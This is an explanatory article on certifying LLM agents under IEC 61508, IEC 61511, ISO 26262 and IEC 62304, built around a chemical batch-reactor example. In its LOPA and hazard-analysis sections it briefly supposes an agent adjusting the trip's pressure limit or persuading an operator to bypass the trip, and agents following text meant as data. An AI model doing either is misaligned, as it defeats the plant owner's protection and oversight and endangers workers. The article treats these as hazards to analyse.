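# Certifying LLM agents under existing functional safety standards

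## Functional safety, certification and LLM agents

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system acting correctly when needed. The central standard is IEC 61508, first published by the International Electrotechnical Commission in 1998, and related standards cover cars, process plants, machinery and railways. These standards set out how companies must specify, build, check and maintain electronic and software systems whose failure could injure people. They were written for programmable controllers and hand-written code. An LLM agent is a different kind of component. It is a large language model running in a loop that reads observations, decides, and acts through software tools or equipment. Whether one could be certified depends on what the standards mean by safety, failure and certificate, and on the agent's job.

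### Safety functions and safe states

IEC's introductory guide, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), uses an electric motor to show what counts as functional safety. A thermal sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat is functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because nothing has to react to the rising temperature.

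A safety function is a defined action that brings or keeps equipment in a safe state. The guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift for cleaning. A hazard analysis might show that the brake must act before the cover has risen 5 mm, and that the blade must stop within one second. Those two figures describe the safety function. A separate requirement, called safety integrity, is how certain one must be that the function will work. The required certainty rises with the severity of the injury (a bruise or a lost hand) and with how often someone lifts the cover. IEC 61508 grades safety integrity in four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4.

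A safety function usually depends on a chain of equipment. In a typical system, as described in the safety encyclopaedia of the ILO, the UN's labour agency, a sensor detects the unsafe condition, programmable electronics process the signal, and an actuator removes power from a motor or opens a valve to relieve pressure. The IEC counts the whole chain, including any critical action by a human operator, as the safety-related system.

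A safe state is a condition of the equipment in which the hazard is absent or acceptably unlikely. For the blade, that means standing still with the power off. IADC's *Safe State*, an entry in the drilling industry's lexicon, notes that some safe states exist only as long as something keeps controlling the process. A vessel of reacting chemicals, for example, may still need cooling after everything else is shut down.

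### Random and systematic failure

IEC 61508 divides the failures of a safety-related system into random hardware failures and systematic failures. Ladkin (2018) quotes both definitions from the 2010 edition in *Systematic and random error in systems*. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation. Engineers cannot predict when a particular part will break, but they can estimate the failure rate for many such parts with reasonable accuracy. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the specification, the design or the code. It recurs whenever its conditions do, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation removes it. Repair usually does not help. Simple redundancy does not help either, according to exida's *Systematic failure*, because two copies of a faulty program share the fault.

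Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. A language model's bad decision is also a systematic failure, even when the model chooses its words at random, because no hardware has degraded. This matters for certification because IEC holds that the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be quantified, and the standard relies on rigorous development to keep them rare.

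Protection systems used electromechanical relays until the 1980s. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university course text, recounts engineers' early objections to programmable controllers: their logic was less transparent than wiring, faults could stay hidden until rare conditions triggered them, changes were too easy to make, and software development methods were immature. All of these objections apply to language models today. Programmable controllers eventually won acceptance, so such objections can be overcome, but this took restricted programming languages, code review and libraries of certified functions. It is hard to see what the equivalents would be for a neural network.

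### The safety lifecycle

The requirements of IEC 61508 follow a safety lifecycle of sixteen phases. In phases 1 to 5, engineers define the concept and scope, analyse the hazards, write the overall safety requirements and allocate them to particular systems. The hazard analysis covers the "equipment under control", such as a machine, a vehicle or part of a plant, together with its ordinary control system. Engineers first analyse the equipment without safety systems to determine whether it needs them.

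Phases 6 to 8 are for planning installation, validation, operation and maintenance. Phase 9 produces the specification for the electronic safety system, phase 10 produces the system itself, and phase 11 produces any other protection. Installation and on-site validation follow (12 and 13), then operation and maintenance (14), modification (15) and decommissioning (16). A modification often requires a return to an earlier phase. Lundteigen notes that even a new setpoint may require the owner to revise the hazard analysis.

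Manufacturers mostly work in phases 9 and 10, while the plant owner is responsible for all sixteen. Operation and modification can last 10 to 30 years, much longer than the life of any language model so far. During that time, the owner records failures, recalculates reliability and reviews every proposed change.

Independent reviewers check the work at intervals in functional safety assessments. IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, proposes five points at which to hold one. The assessment before start-up is mandatory, and so are repeats during operation, for example every five years. According to Lundteigen, one or two people typically prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on site spot-checking the main documents and questioning staff. They judge whether the methods were appropriate and whether the project team overlooked anything. They therefore rely heavily on the records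 from development.

### Who certifies what, and with what legal force

IEC does not certify anything itself. In the 2025 draft of Part 1 of the third edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, it leaves conformity assessment to independent certification bodies and disclaims responsibility for their work. The best-known of these bodies are exida and the German TÜV companies. To conform, a company must demonstrate that it has met every relevant requirement to the specified level. The draft suggests a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, as one way to do this.

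A certificate usually covers a product, such as a pressure transmitter or a controller, along with the tools and procedures for using it. Lundteigen gives the example of a safety controller from the engineering company ABB. TÜV SÜD's certificate covers the controller's reliability, and ABB documents the associated work processes in a safety manual. Among other things, the manual restricts the programming languages customers may use at each SIL.

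Strictly speaking, a SIL applies to a complete safety function, from sensor to actuator. Companies can apply the standard to a component, but according to the IEC draft, this does not give the component a final SIL. A "SIL 3 controller" is a controller suitable for use in a SIL 3 function, and whoever builds the function must still show that the whole chain reaches SIL 3. Similarly, "SIL-certified language model" could at best mean a model suitable for use in a function with a given SIL.

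Certificates also vary in how much assurance they provide. Intertek (2026) warns that there is no uniform method for issuing them under IEC 61508, that certification bodies interpret the standard differently, and that a buyer may not understand what was actually assessed. Intertek is a certification company with a commercial interest in this warning, but the lack of a common scheme is a real gap. A new technology would widen it, and two bodies could assess the same agent and certify quite different things.

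In law, IEC standards are recommendations. The European Union can "harmonise" a standard under one of its laws, and a product that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. IEC 61508 does not have this status under any EU directive, according to the consultancy Gofore's article *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025). IEC 62061, a machinery standard, has it for some requirements of the Machinery Directive, according to an older IEC text in Omron's *Is Application Of IEC 61508 Compulsory Under Any EC Directive?*. A manufacturer may still prove compliance by other means, but one who relies on IEC 61508 must explain in the product's technical file how the standard supports each relevant legal requirement.

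The standard matters more in practice than this suggests. Companies in many industries must give authorities evidence that their systems are safe, or they can lose access to a market or have to stop operating. They usually provide this evidence by showing that they meet functional safety standards.

### The family of standards

IEC 61508 is a basic standard. Manufacturers apply it directly to products they sell to several industries, and committees use it as the starting point for standards in their own sectors.

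| Standard | Field | Relation to IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Adaptation, with its own grades, ASIL A to D |
| IEC 61511 | Process plants | Sector standard for plant owners and system integrators |
| IEC 62061 | Machinery | Sector standard, close to the original |
| ISO 13849 | Machinery | Alternative to IEC 62061 with older roots |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Stands apart |

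A manufacturer certifies a transmitter or a controller under IEC 61508, and an engineering company combines such products into a plant's protection system under IEC 61511. Machinery has two standards because ISO 13849 was already in wide use when IEC 62061 appeared, and a machine builder may choose either. For cars, ISO 26262 covers both systematic and random failures (ISO, 2018).

Medicine is the exception. Charts of the family, including Lundteigen's, often show IEC 62304, which governs how a company develops and maintains medical software. But the foreword material reproduced by the Estonian standards body (EVS, 2010) excludes medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series from IEC 61508's role as a cross-industry standard. IEC 62304 classifies software by the harm a failure could do and does not use SILs, so a result under IEC 61508 does not carry over to it.

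The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the project's listing (IEC, 2026), and publication will probably follow in 2027. The new edition uses "software technology classes" to clarify how far its scope extends to artificial intelligence.

### The parts of an LLM agent

An LLM agent is built around a language model, which consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. The model uses these weights to compute a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a given text. A reviewer reading the weights would not find a rule such as "close the valve above this pressure" written on any line.

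Sampling turns the probabilities into text. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It can take the most probable token every time or draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less likely tokens.

The prompt holds the agent's standing instructions. The context is everything the model receives at a given step, including the prompt, recent sensor readings, messages from people and the results of earlier actions. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark which parts are instructions and which are data, but the model follows these marks only because of its training, and it can fail to follow them.

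The model's output is also text. To act, it writes a request in an agreed format, and other software carries it out by calling a tool, such as a database query or a command to a valve. The model's weights do not change during operation, so the software provides memory by storing notes outside the model and adding them to the context later. These notes can change the agent's behavior even though its weights stay the same.

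Ordinary code around the model formats the readings, repeats the loop, executes the tool calls and enforces limits. Engineers can specify, review and test this code like any other program. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the agent observes, reasons, acts and updates its memory until some condition ends it. They warn that errors can accumulate across iterations and that some actions are irreversible. A certificate that covered only the model would leave out much of what determines the agent's behaviour.

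### A batch reactor as the running example

Suppose a chemical plant makes a product in batches in a closed vessel. Operators put one reactant in the vessel and feed in a second through a valve. The reaction gives off heat, which a cooling system removes. An LLM agent supervises each batch. It reads the temperature, pressure and level sensors and the operators' typed messages. It can change the temperature setpoints and open or shut the feed valve.

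The hazard is overfeeding, in which the second reactant enters the vessel faster than it reacts and builds up. When the excess reacts, it can release heat faster than the cooling removes it, which raises the pressure and can burst the vessel. The agent could cause this by leaving the valve open, or by lowering the temperature setpoint, which looks cautious but slows the reaction so that unreacted feed accumulates. It could also misread an operator's instruction to "hold the feed" and keep the feed at its present rate when the operator meant to stop it. That misreading would be a systematic failure, whereas a valve sticking open through wear would be a random one.

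The obvious safety function is to shut the feed valve when the pressure passes a limit. Lundteigen uses a very similar example, a reactor trip on high pressure, to show how engineers turn a one-sentence requirement into a design. A safety input module receives the pressure signal, a dedicated safety controller runs the shutdown logic, and an output module commands the valve. None of these components has to interpret language. Shutting the valve does not remove what is already in the vessel, so the plant would probably also need a relief valve or emergency cooling.

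### Three roles for a language model

A model could write the program for that safety controller without helping to run the plant. Use of this general kind has begun. Siemens launched an AI agent for industrial automation engineering in April 2026, according to Elektroniknet's *AI agent for industrial automation with two new functions* (2026). Part 3 of the standard, IEC (2010), covers software that developers use to build a safety-related system and sets requirements for support tools. The finished program is ordinary code, which engineers can review and test before it controls anything. The remaining sections leave this use aside because it is a question about tools.

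In the second role, the agent controls the equipment and a separate system protects it. For example, the agent runs the batch, and the safety controller shuts the valve whatever the agent does. Under IEC 61508, the agent is part of the control system of the equipment under control. The hazard analysis still has to consider how often the agent's mistakes would trigger the protection. Industry is already building similar safety architectures for other kinds of AI. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes one that the German research institute developed for Hitachi so that AI-based controllers can run industrial robots safely.

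In the third role, the agent performs the safety function itself. The plant has no independent trip, so the agent must detect the rising pressure and shut the valve. IEC allows a control system to carry out safety functions, but the system then becomes safety-related and must meet the full requirements. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI in this role.

An agent deployed as a guarded controller can easily take on a safety function. IEC's list of safety-related systems includes decision support tools whose erroneous results affect safety. An agent with no access to the valve could fall under that description if operators relied on its advice about when to stop feeding. An agent also takes on a safety function, even with no change to its software, if the plant's hazard analysis assumes that overfeeding will be rare because the agent monitors for it.

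## How the standards set a target for failures

The trip on the batch reactor will sometimes fail, and the plant's owner has to decide how often is acceptable. Engineers estimate how often the vessel would burst without the trip and compare that with how often it may burst. The trip must be reliable enough to reduce the first rate to the second. Engineers can use the same calculation to work out how letting a language model control the feed valve would affect the risk.

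### From hazard to required integrity

*IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) follows the derivation through the early phases of the lifecycle. Engineers list the hazardous events that the equipment and its control system could cause in normal running, in unusual conditions and after faults, and they must include reasonably foreseeable misuse and deliberate interference. They trace the sequences that lead to each event and estimate the risk, or at least the consequences.

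Each hazardous event then gets its own overall safety function. Engineers first describe only what the function has to achieve, for example "keep unreacted feed below the amount that could burst the vessel". They then add an integrity requirement, stated as either the risk reduction needed or a tolerable rate for the hazardous event. Finally, they divide the work among particular systems, such as the relief valve and the trip. Each electronic system gets a target failure measure, a number that determines its SIL.

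IEC does not prescribe a method for this. Part 5 of IEC 61508 contains only example methods, simplified to show the principles. The tolerable risk also comes from outside the standard. Ed Marszal, who has worked on the American process-safety committee since 1994, says in his consultancy Kenexis's podcast on IEC 61511 that some countries set numerical limits on fatal accidents to people outside the plant, while the United States leaves the judgement to companies. Two competent teams could therefore reach different SILs for the same reactor.

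Fowler also warns that a reliable safety function can still leave too much risk. He breaks down the risk reduction it delivers as follows:

actual reduction = maximum reduction − loss − corruption

The maximum is the risk reduction the function would achieve if it never failed. Loss is the part of that reduction missed when the function does not act. Corruption is new risk the function creates by acting at the wrong time or in the wrong way. A pressure trip that can only shut one valve can cause little corruption, but a language model doing the same job can cause more because it might shut off the cooling water instead of the feed. The target failure measure has to cover corruption too.

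### The SIL tables

The form of the target depends on how often the equipment needs the safety function. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, classes a function as low demand if it is needed no more than once a year. The target for a low demand function is a PFD, the average probability that it fails when needed. If the function is needed more often or works continuously, the target is a PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

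| SIL | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor (1/PFD) | PFH (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two scales match at about one demand a year. At that rate, a function that fails on one demand in ten fails dangerously about 10⁻⁵ times an hour, since a year has 8,760 hours. Process plants mostly use the PFD column for their trips, while machine builders mostly use the PFH column because the main requirements in IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the current text of IEC 62061, are for high or continuous demand.

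The 2025 draft of the third edition keeps both scales. In it, IEC sets 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ as the lowest targets for any single system because it judges that relatively complex systems cannot currently do better. Since systematic failures generally have no measurable rate, the draft lets a developer who has met all the requirements for a given SIL claim to have achieved the target. For software, then, "SIL 2" stands for a set of development practices rather than an observed failure rate.

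### Cars and medical software

Under ISO 26262, engineers determine the grade by rating a malfunction in a particular driving situation on three scales, without estimating a failure rate. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how common the driving situation is. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how easily the driver or others could avoid harm, and C3 means that fewer than nine in ten could.

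A table converts the three ratings into an ASIL. If none of them is zero, adding their digits gives the same result: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Sudden full steering at motorway speed would rate S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10, so it would be ASIL D. If most drivers could correct it (C2), it would be ASIL C. An agent that drives with nobody ready to take over cannot get this lower rating, because there is no driver to correct the steering.

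IEC 62304 goes further and has manufacturers assume that the software will fail. LDRA, a maker of software testing tools, summarises the standard's classes by the possible injury: none for class A, non-serious injury for class B, and serious injury or death for class C. Since a 2015 amendment, manufacturers have used a decision tree, which LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* reproduces. They start at class C and ask whether a software failure could lead to a hazardous situation. If it could, they consider any protection outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on a pump. If that protection makes the risk acceptable, the software is class A. If not, the severity of the possible injury decides between B and C.

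The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, says manufacturers tend to overlook that the assumed failure probability of 1 applies only when choosing the class. For a language model, the assumption means the manufacturer does not have to justify an estimate of how often the model errs at this step. It also means that good test results cannot lower the model's class, which only protection outside the model can do.

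A draft second edition would replace the three classes with two levels, the lower for class A and the higher for B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). The committee then received almost 1,500 comments, and the Johner Institute now expects publication in 2029 at the earliest.

### The reactor by layer of protection analysis

Process engineers often set SILs by layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. A LOPA scenario has an initiating event, the independent layers that could stop it, and the consequence if all of them fail. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the event by the failure probability of each layer.

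Suppose the agent causes a dangerous overfeed 0.5 times a year, or once every two years. The relief valve fails to open on one demand in a hundred. The owner will tolerate a burst vessel 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. (These figures are invented, though a factor of a hundred is a common credit for a relief valve.) Without a trip, the vessel would burst

0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a year,

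or once in 200 years. The trip therefore needs a PFD of

0.00001 / 0.005 = 0.002.

The safety function is allowed to miss one demand in 500, which puts it in SIL 2. This calculation follows the general rule in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which is to divide the tolerable rate of the hazard by the rate of demands.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each contributes.

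| Case | Required PFD of the trip | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, relief valve | 0.002 | 2 |
| Conventional controller (0.1 overfeeds a year), relief valve | 0.01 | 1 |
| Agent, relief valve, operator responding to an alarm | 0.02 | 1 |
| Agent, no relief valve | 0.00002 | 4 |

Replacing a conventional controller with the agent raises the trip's required SIL by one here. The added expense is not prohibitive, since SIL 2 trips are ordinary products. An operator with a separate alarm could bring the requirement back down by one level. HSE's typical figure is that an operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, or one in a hundred with exceptional care over alarms and training. Losing the relief valve would be much worse. The first edition of IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003) told owners to avoid SIL 4 functions wherever reasonably practicable and to consider changing the process or adding layers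 instead.

If the agent overfed the vessel once a year, the required PFD would be 0.001, the lower limit of the SIL 2 range. If demands were more frequent, the low demand column would no longer apply.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. IEC's example of a violation is a process whose deposits plug both the relief valve and the trip's pressure sensor. An agent could also violate independence if it can adjust the trip's pressure limit or persuade an operator to bypass the trip, because one bad decision could both cause the overfeed and disable the trip. The true burst rate would then be far higher than the calculated one.

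### The credit an ordinary control system may claim

Both standards limit how low a failure rate an owner can claim for an ordinary control system in this calculation. Under IEC 61508-1, an owner who claims that a control function fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁵ times an hour must treat the control system as safety-related and meet the full standard. IEC 61511 sets the same limit for a control system whose failure starts an accident. This limit is about one failure every 11 years, which most companies round to 0.1 a year.

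According to Marszal, engineers complain about this limit in almost every LOPA meeting. At that rate, a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous loop failures a year, and he agrees that real loops do better. He still defends the limit for two reasons. First, it is the bottom of SIL 1, so anyone who claims a lower failure rate is claiming a safety-rated controller without having built one. Second, people change ordinary control systems without much oversight and introduce errors when they do. The second reason is stronger for an agent, because anyone with access can reword its prompt in a minute.

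The agent's 0.5 overfeeds a year is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, nearly six times the limit. Neither standard excludes the agent for that reason, because the limit only restricts how low a failure rate an owner may claim. The owner may enter a higher rate and buy a more reliable trip to compensate, but an honest rate is difficult to find.

HSE expects the owner to support a control system's failure rate with operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis or industry data. For a conventional loop, companies use the standard 0.1 without examining the loop, because plants have long experience with such equipment. That experience doesn't apply to an LLM agent. Hardware reliability data don't measure how often the agent makes bad decisions, and demonstrating a low rate takes a great deal of testing. The 0.5 also has to be the total for every route to an overfeed, including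 the open valve, the lowered setpoint and the misread "hold the feed". Any route that nobody thought of is counted as zero in that total.

HSE's guidance is old and does not mention language models, but it describes a learning system in direct control of a process as novel and in need of adequate risk assessment. It also covers a case very close to the reactor, in which a control system's batch sequence mixes materials that could react dangerously in the wrong quantities. The owner then needs protection of sufficient integrity outside that control system.

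An ordinary control system can also earn credit as a protection layer, for example if a cooling pump fails and the controller responds by stopping the feed. The credit is a risk reduction factor of at most 10, so the analyst must assume that the layer fails at least one time in ten. The analyst may count up to two layers that run through the same control system, but only one if the control system itself caused the event. In another episode of the podcast, Kenexis recommends that the two layers have separate sensors, input and output cards and valves, and share only the processor. A backup controller that takes over when the first one fails does not count as independent, because the two have parts in common and can share an undetected fault. By the same logic, a second copy of the same language model would not count as an independent check on the first.

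To earn the factor of 10, an agent would have to stop the feed at least nine times out of ten when a pump fails, which a good current model could probably do. The other conditions are harder to meet. Under Marszal's list, any credited layer must be designed specifically for the hazard, tested regularly and protected against tampering, and changes to it must be controlled. An agent that carries notes from one batch to the next may behave differently in March than it did when tested in January. An owner could keep the prompt, model version and memory unchanged, but then a few lines of ordinary code might as well do most of the work of stopping the feed.

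### Hazard analysis when the list of actions is open

IEC 61511 requires owners to describe every identified hazardous event, with its contributing factors, likelihood and consequences, in each operating condition from start-up to emergency shutdown. This works well for equipment with few ways to fail, such as a feed valve, which can stick open, stick shut, leak or move too slowly. An engineer can work out what each failure would cause.

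An agent with ten software tools can make 100,000 different sequences of five calls, even before counting differences in the values or messages it sends. No team can review these one by one, but as long as few of the tools affect the process, the list of hazardous outcomes is short, and engineers can review that instead. The agent in the example can affect the vessel only through the feed valve and the temperature setpoints, so engineers can work out what happens at the worst combination of valve position and setpoint, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

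That defence weakens with each tool that lets the agent affect the process indirectly. An agent that can write to the shift log might record a sensor as faulty, and the next shift might ignore a true reading. An agent that can edit recipes could cause an overfeed in a later batch. If an agent can write and run its own programs, the tool list barely limits what it can do.

The standards cover only what is reasonably foreseeable, and people can disagree about what that includes. Engineers already know that agents misread instructions and can follow text they should have treated as data. An assessor would have good reason to call both failures foreseeable, even though nobody can predict the exact sequence of calls behind an agent's next mistake.

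### What STPA adds and leaves out

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that examines how a system is controlled. Older methods, such as failure mode and effects analysis, mostly examine how each part of a system could fail. Mylius (2025) argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that this misses hazards from interactions between parts. In STPA, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls what, including people and organisations, and examine every control action in the diagram. Finally, they work out scenarios that would produce the unsafe control actions.

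For each action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller does not take it, takes it when it is unsafe, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for the wrong length of time. On the reactor, the agent might fail to shut the feed valve when the stirrer stops. It might open the valve while the cooling is off, start the feed before the vessel is warm enough for the reaction, or keep feeding after the full charge is in. This analysis suits a language model because it covers failures in which nothing breaks, and the analyst does not have to know how the model reached its decision.

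Mylius reports a pilot of STPA at Google in which two engineers needed only five months of part-time work to find defects in a software service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include model calls missing from the log, results that come from two different model versions without any warning, and a tampered system description that steers the output. The reactor agent could have close equivalents of all three, which a conventional study of valves and pumps would probably miss.

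STPA can add "the agent starts the feed too early" to the list of causes, but it doesn't give the LOPA team a frequency for it. It also covers only the control actions on the diagram. If one of those is "run a program", that single entry could mean almost any action, and the four questions have no definite answers. The owner can fix this by replacing that tool with a short list of commands with fixed ranges. Adding a tool later would then be a modification, and the owner would have to return to the hazard analysis.

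## What the standards require of software, and where a language model falls short

If the owner gives the agent the third role, it must detect the rising pressure and shut the feed valve itself. Its software then has to meet Part 3 of IEC 61508, which specifies what developers must document, build and check at each step from the first requirement to the final test. Part 3 assumes that a programmer wrote the software.

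### Why the standards grade the development process

Software's failure rate depends on its inputs. A program with one bug may never fail on one set of inputs and fail every time on another. Developers also fix the bugs they find, and each fix creates a new program with no failure record. A measured rate is therefore hard to obtain and quickly goes out of date.

IEC lets developers who follow the methods for a safety integrity level (SIL) claim that level's target failure rate. In the 2025 draft of Part 3, IEC describes its requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults as based on experience and judgement from industrial practice. The link between the methods and the failure rates is therefore well-informed engineering opinion. An advisory annex on operating experience in Part 7 is a partial exception. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components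 from Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a program built to SIL 1 that could qualify for SIL 2 after enough successful use.

IEC 61508 also grades evidence by rigour. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), an industry group's guide for developers and assessors, reproduces the scale from an annex to Part 3. R1 evidence has limited or no objective acceptance criteria, as when testers choose black-box tests by judgement. R2 evidence has objective criteria, such as measured test coverage. R3 evidence is systematic reasoning that a property holds, such as a formal proof. The annex suggests R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest available rigour for SIL 4.

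A red-team exercise, in which testers hunt for prompts that make a model misbehave, would probably count as R1. The reactor trip is SIL 2, so R1 evidence could be acceptable where Part 3 calls for testing. The larger problem is that a model's developer has no evidence to offer for some steps.

### Requirements and architecture

Developers begin by specifying what the software must do. In Lundteigen's sample requirements for a reactor, the software must trip within 500 milliseconds on high pressure, as indicated by at least two of three pressure transmitters, and go to a predefined safe state if a signal is invalid. An assessor checks that each requirement is precise, unambiguous and testable on its own, and that the requirements cover every mode of operation and the transitions between modes. Structured natural language may be acceptable at SIL 1 and 2.

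An agent's developer could copy those four entries unchanged, because they describe the job rather than the software that does it. Precise requirements are harder to write for the parts of the job that people would want a language model to do. For example, "Shut the valve when the operator's message means stop feeding" is not precise, since nobody can list all the messages that mean this. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the same difficulty with recognising pedestrians, and argues that training examples cannot replace a specification because the examples are finite while a specification covers every possible input.

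They propose a decision gate. If developers can specify a requirement completely, they must program it and may not use machine learning. The pressure trip would go to ordinary code at once. For whatever remains, developers write the strongest partial specification they can, along with requirements for the data used in training and testing. A partial specification is a constraint on every input I and the output F(I) that the model gives for it:

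if I satisfies the precondition, then I and F(I) together must satisfy the postcondition.

For the reactor, the precondition might be that the cooling is off, and the postcondition might be that the agent does not open the feed valve. Another kind of constraint is an invariant, F(g(I)) = F(I), where g is a change to the input that should make no difference. For example, rewording "stop the feed" as "shut off the feed" should not change the agent's action.

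Salay and Czarnecki point out that such constraints can rest on terms that are just as hard to define. The constraint that a pedestrian has legs and a torso, for example, leaves "leg" undefined. The rewording rule has this weakness because it depends on when two messages mean the same thing. The cooling rule avoids it by referring only to a sensor reading and a valve command, but a few lines of code could enforce that rule without the model.

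Developers next design the architecture, dividing the software into components with defined interfaces and keeping the safety-related part as small as they can. If safety functions with different SILs share software, all of it must meet the highest of those SILs unless developers can show that the functions are independent.

A developer can separate an agent's model from the code around it, but cannot divide the model itself in this way. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) note in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that a neural network's layers are a generic structure for running calculations, while training determines what the network does. Even if a researcher identifies parts inside the model, retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. The model may also use the same weights to interpret pressure readings and to translate French. The whole model would therefore have to take the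 SIL of its most demanding function.

In the next step, detailed design, developers specify each module and its tests before writing the code. A model's developer can document the network, the training data and the training procedure, but this doesn't explain how the model selects an action, such as shutting a valve. The prompt is closer to a design document because reviewers can check it against the requirements, but they cannot assume that the model will follow it.

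### Coding rules, review and static analysis

Part 3 calls for a strongly typed programming language, a safer subset of languages such as C, and a written coding standard. Code review is mandatory at every SIL. Even a change to the compiler's optimisation level counts as a significant modification.

No reviewer can check a model's weights against a design. Classifying the weights as data rather than code would not avoid the problem, because Part 3 also requires the developer to verify that data values are correct. An engineer can compare a table of alarm limits with the plant's documents, but no document gives the correct value of a particular weight.

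Static analysis tools examine a program without running it, searching for faults such as unreachable code, variables used before they have a value, and arithmetic that overflows. The 61508 Association expects static analysis at every SIL, with deeper analysis at higher ones. The developer of an agent can analyse the loop, the tool interface and the program that multiplies the weights. Even if all three pass, the agent could still misread "hold the feed".

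Small neural networks have a closer equivalent, because a solver can sometimes prove that no input within a given range leads to a forbidden output. Salay and colleagues cite early tools of this kind. Such a proof would be R3 evidence, which is more than SIL 2 requires. But these tools have worked on networks far smaller than a language model, and they need the property stated mathematically, which an engineer can do for "pressure above 8 bar" but not for "the operator meant stop".

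### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Assessors look for tests that cover every entry point (each place where execution can enter a module) at SIL 1, every statement at SIL 2, and every branch at SIL 3. At SIL 4 they look for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Developers who do not reach this coverage must record a justification.

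Suppose the trip's code shuts the valve if the pressure is high, or if the temperature is high and the stirrer has stopped. Four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Pressure high | Temperature high | Stirrer stopped | Valve shuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No |

Test 1 alone executes every statement, and tests 1 and 2 together take both branches. Code that ignored the temperature and the stirrer would pass both tests but fail test 3. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pressure, tests 2 and 3 only in the temperature, and tests 3 and 4 only in the stirrer, so each condition has a pair of tests that shows its effect.

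Full coverage doesn't prove that code is correct. It does show that no part of the code went untested, and code that no test reaches may do something nobody asked for. Coverage is informative because inputs that follow the same path run the same instructions, so one test tells engineers something about the rest. (Not everything: a division on that path may still fail for one particular value.)

Statement coverage is almost useless for a neural network. A single prompt runs nearly every line of the program that multiplies the weights, because the program performs the same operations on any text. Some models send each token through only part of the network, but training determines that routing too.

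Researchers have proposed counting neurons instead, for example the share whose output exceeds some threshold in at least one test. The resulting percentage looks like branch coverage, but individual neurons, unlike branches, don't correspond to requirements. A programmer writes a branch to treat two cases differently, and a reviewer can ask which requirement it serves. A neuron's effect depends on thousands of others. A test set could activate every neuron even if it included no ambiguous messages from an operator.

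A developer can also sort possible prompts into categories, such as start-up, cooling failure and contradictory instructions, and test some from each. This is worth doing, and Salay and colleagues recommend similar coverage measures for training data. But two prompts in the same category may lead to different actions, so ten correct responses to cooling failures don't establish that the model will handle an eleventh correctly. The developer also chooses the categories, so the tests cover only the kinds of situation the developer thought of and can miss behaviour that structural coverage could reveal.

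### Worst-case execution time

A trip that comes too late is a failure even if it is correct, so developers need a limit on how long the software can take. The assessor looks for a predictable schedule, such as a cycle with a guaranteed maximum length. The deadline comes from the process safety time, which is the interval between the initial fault and the accident if the safety function does not act.

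This requirement is easier for a language model to meet than most of the others. On dedicated hardware, with fixed limits on context and output tokens, an engineer could establish an upper bound on the response time. If each token took at most 20 milliseconds (an invented figure), the model could generate 25 tokens within Lundteigen's 500 milliseconds, ignoring the time needed to read the input. That is enough for a short command to the valve but leaves little room for reasoning. If the chemical reaction is slow, the model might have minutes to respond.

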